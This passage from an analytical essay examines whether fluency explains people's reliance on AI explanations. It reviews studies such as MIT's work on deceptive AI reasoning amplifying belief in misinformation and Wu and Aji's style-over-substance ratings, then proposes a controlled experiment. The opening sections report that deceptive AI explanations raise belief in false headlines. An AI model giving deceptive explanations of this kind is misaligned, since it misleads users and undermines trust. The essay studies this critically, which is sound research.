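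Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. For true headlines, ratings changed by an average of 0.94 points after a deceptive explanation and 0.54 after an honest one. For false headlines, the changes were 0.68 and 0.39. (An appendix table labels these results as headlines and trivia, but the number of judgments fits the labels in the text.) The researchers suggest that deceptive explanations may be more novel or emotional. A simpler reason is that people already leaned towards the truth. Someone who rates a true headline 4 can move up by only one point after an honest explanation, but can move down by three after a deceptive one. The larger change is therefore weak evidence that the deceptive explanations were more persuasive.

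The honest and deceptive explanations did not differ significantly in length or grade level, a measure of how hard a text is to read, so differences in readability are unlikely to explain the larger change. The paper describes a plan to test whether reading ease altered the effect of deceptive explanations, but its results section does not discuss the outcome.

In MIT Media Lab's *Deceptive Reasoning by AI Can Amplify Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), the finding most relevant to fluency is that the logical validity of explanations affected belief in false headlines. An explanation counted as invalid if the verdict did not follow from it, even assuming the explanation was true. The paper describes invalid explanations as unrelated to the headline. Compared with honest feedback, deceptive feedback raised belief in false headlines by 0.92 points when the explanation was valid and by 0.57 when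 it was invalid (p = 0.02 for the difference). This suggests that readers notice whether an explanation supports its verdict, although validity made no significant difference for true headlines or trivia.

The result is less secure than it looks. The researchers did not create the invalid explanations by changing the logic of valid ones, so the two kinds may have differed in other ways. The paper describes an analysis of people who saw explanations, but its table lists 11,780 judgments, the total for the whole headline experiment. An explanation that has nothing to do with its headline is also incoherent as well as illogical, which makes it harder to process, so fluency could produce the same result.

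### Experiments that come close

No published experiment appears to have kept the content of an AI explanation fixed, varied only how easy it was to read, and counted the wrong answers people accepted. Utrecht University describes a project on the broader question of how much fluency explains why wording affects how convincing a text is. The university states that no research has investigated this question. The project will compare texts written by people and by language models.

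In the closest experiments with AI text, the content changed along with the wording. For *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 write 12 versions of the answer to each of 40 general questions, including some with factual errors and others in the style of someone learning English. Judges chose the better of two answers. Wu and Aji converted these choices into Elo ratings, which are also used for chess players. A larger gap between two ratings means that the higher-rated answer wins more often.

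| Answers of about 100 words | Crowd workers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1091 | 1162 |
| One minor factual error | 1074 | 1137 |
| Several major factual errors | 1025 | 892 |
| Correct, with spelling errors | 1041 | 1138 |
| Correct, with grammatical errors | 1015 | 1108 |

Wu and Aji conclude that judges rate answers with factual errors above answers with grammatical errors. But crowd workers rated answers with major factual errors only 10 points higher, which means those answers would win about 51% of the time. These workers seem to have penalized bad grammar about as much as several major falsehoods. By contrast, ratings from the experts, who each had at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, imply that an answer with bad grammar would beat one with major falsehoods 78% of the time, although the experts judged only 200 pairs.

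The crowd workers' ratings fit the fluency argument, but bad grammar also makes a writer look less competent. The judges chose which answer was better, not which was more likely to be true, and the versions differed in advice as well as language.

Hosking and colleagues also had models write in simple or complex language. Complexity didn't significantly affect how many factual errors crowd workers reported, which is slight evidence against fluency as the cause. But the researchers' own checks found fewer factual errors in the complex responses, so the comparison didn't isolate the effect of wording. Cruz and Lombrozo changed the content much less when they replaced plain words with jargon, but they measured satisfaction with scientific explanations rather than reliance on an AI.

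Ease might even make people more careful. In *Using a signal detection approach to understand the impacts of processing fluency* (2024), Fort and Shulman gave 1,019 people an easy or a hard task before asking them to tell true information from false. Some read a message in simple or complex words, and others listed two or eight leaders of technology companies. People found the easy tasks easier. Those who reported more ease felt better able to understand current events, and people who felt better able to understand them were better at detecting misinformation. Both links are correlations, with the same weakness as the mediation analysis of enjoyment. The ease also came from an earlier task, so people had less reason to mistake it for a reaction to the statements they were judging.

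### An experiment that could decide

A direct test would present the same arguments in easy and hard wording, for both right and wrong answers, and include a group that sees only the answers. For the faulty step in the integral, the easy version could be "Now integrate by parts once more. Put in the limits, 0 and π/2. You get K = −1." The hard version could be "K, upon integration by parts once more and insertion of the limits 0 and π/2, equals −1." Both versions contain the same mistake, are about equally long, and sound equally confident. They differ mainly in sentence structure rather than vocabulary, because harder words might make the writer seem more expert.

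| If this is the cause | Easy wording instead of hard | What else should matter |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency | Readers accept more right and more wrong answers | How easy the text feels |
| Explanations as evidence | No change | The quality of the argument, and what readers know about the AI |
| Effort of checking | Readers accept fewer wrong answers when they could find the error | The stakes |
| Belief bias | No change | Readers' opinion of the answer beforehand |
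| Signs of competence | No change | Tone, length and technical terms |

Some wrong answers should have explanations that contain a findable error and others should not, because the fluency and checking-effort hypotheses predict opposite results only when the error can be found. Half the answers should be wrong, so that participants can't do well by accepting everything. Participants should be able to follow the arguments but not solve the problems alone.

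Readers must still be able to understand the argument when the wording is hard. Otherwise, they might accept fewer answers because they missed the case for them, which would look just like an effect of fluency. A few comprehension questions would reveal this. The researchers would also need to check that the easy version felt easier, by timing reading and asking for ratings. The ratings should come after all the judgments or from separate readers, since people who start thinking about the wording may discount the ease it produces.

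The experiment would have to be large. If easy wording raised acceptance of wrong answers from 54% to 59%, it would need about 1,540 judgments of wrong answers for each wording to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If each person judged four wrong answers, that would mean 385 people per group, before allowing for differences in how readily people accept answers.

The answer-only group would show how much of the explanations' effect comes from how easy they are to read. Suppose people accept 50% of wrong answers shown without an explanation, 60% with a hard-to-read explanation and 63% with an easy-to-read one. Fluency would then be a cause, but it would account for only 3 of the 13 percentage points of increase, and something else would have to account for the other 10.
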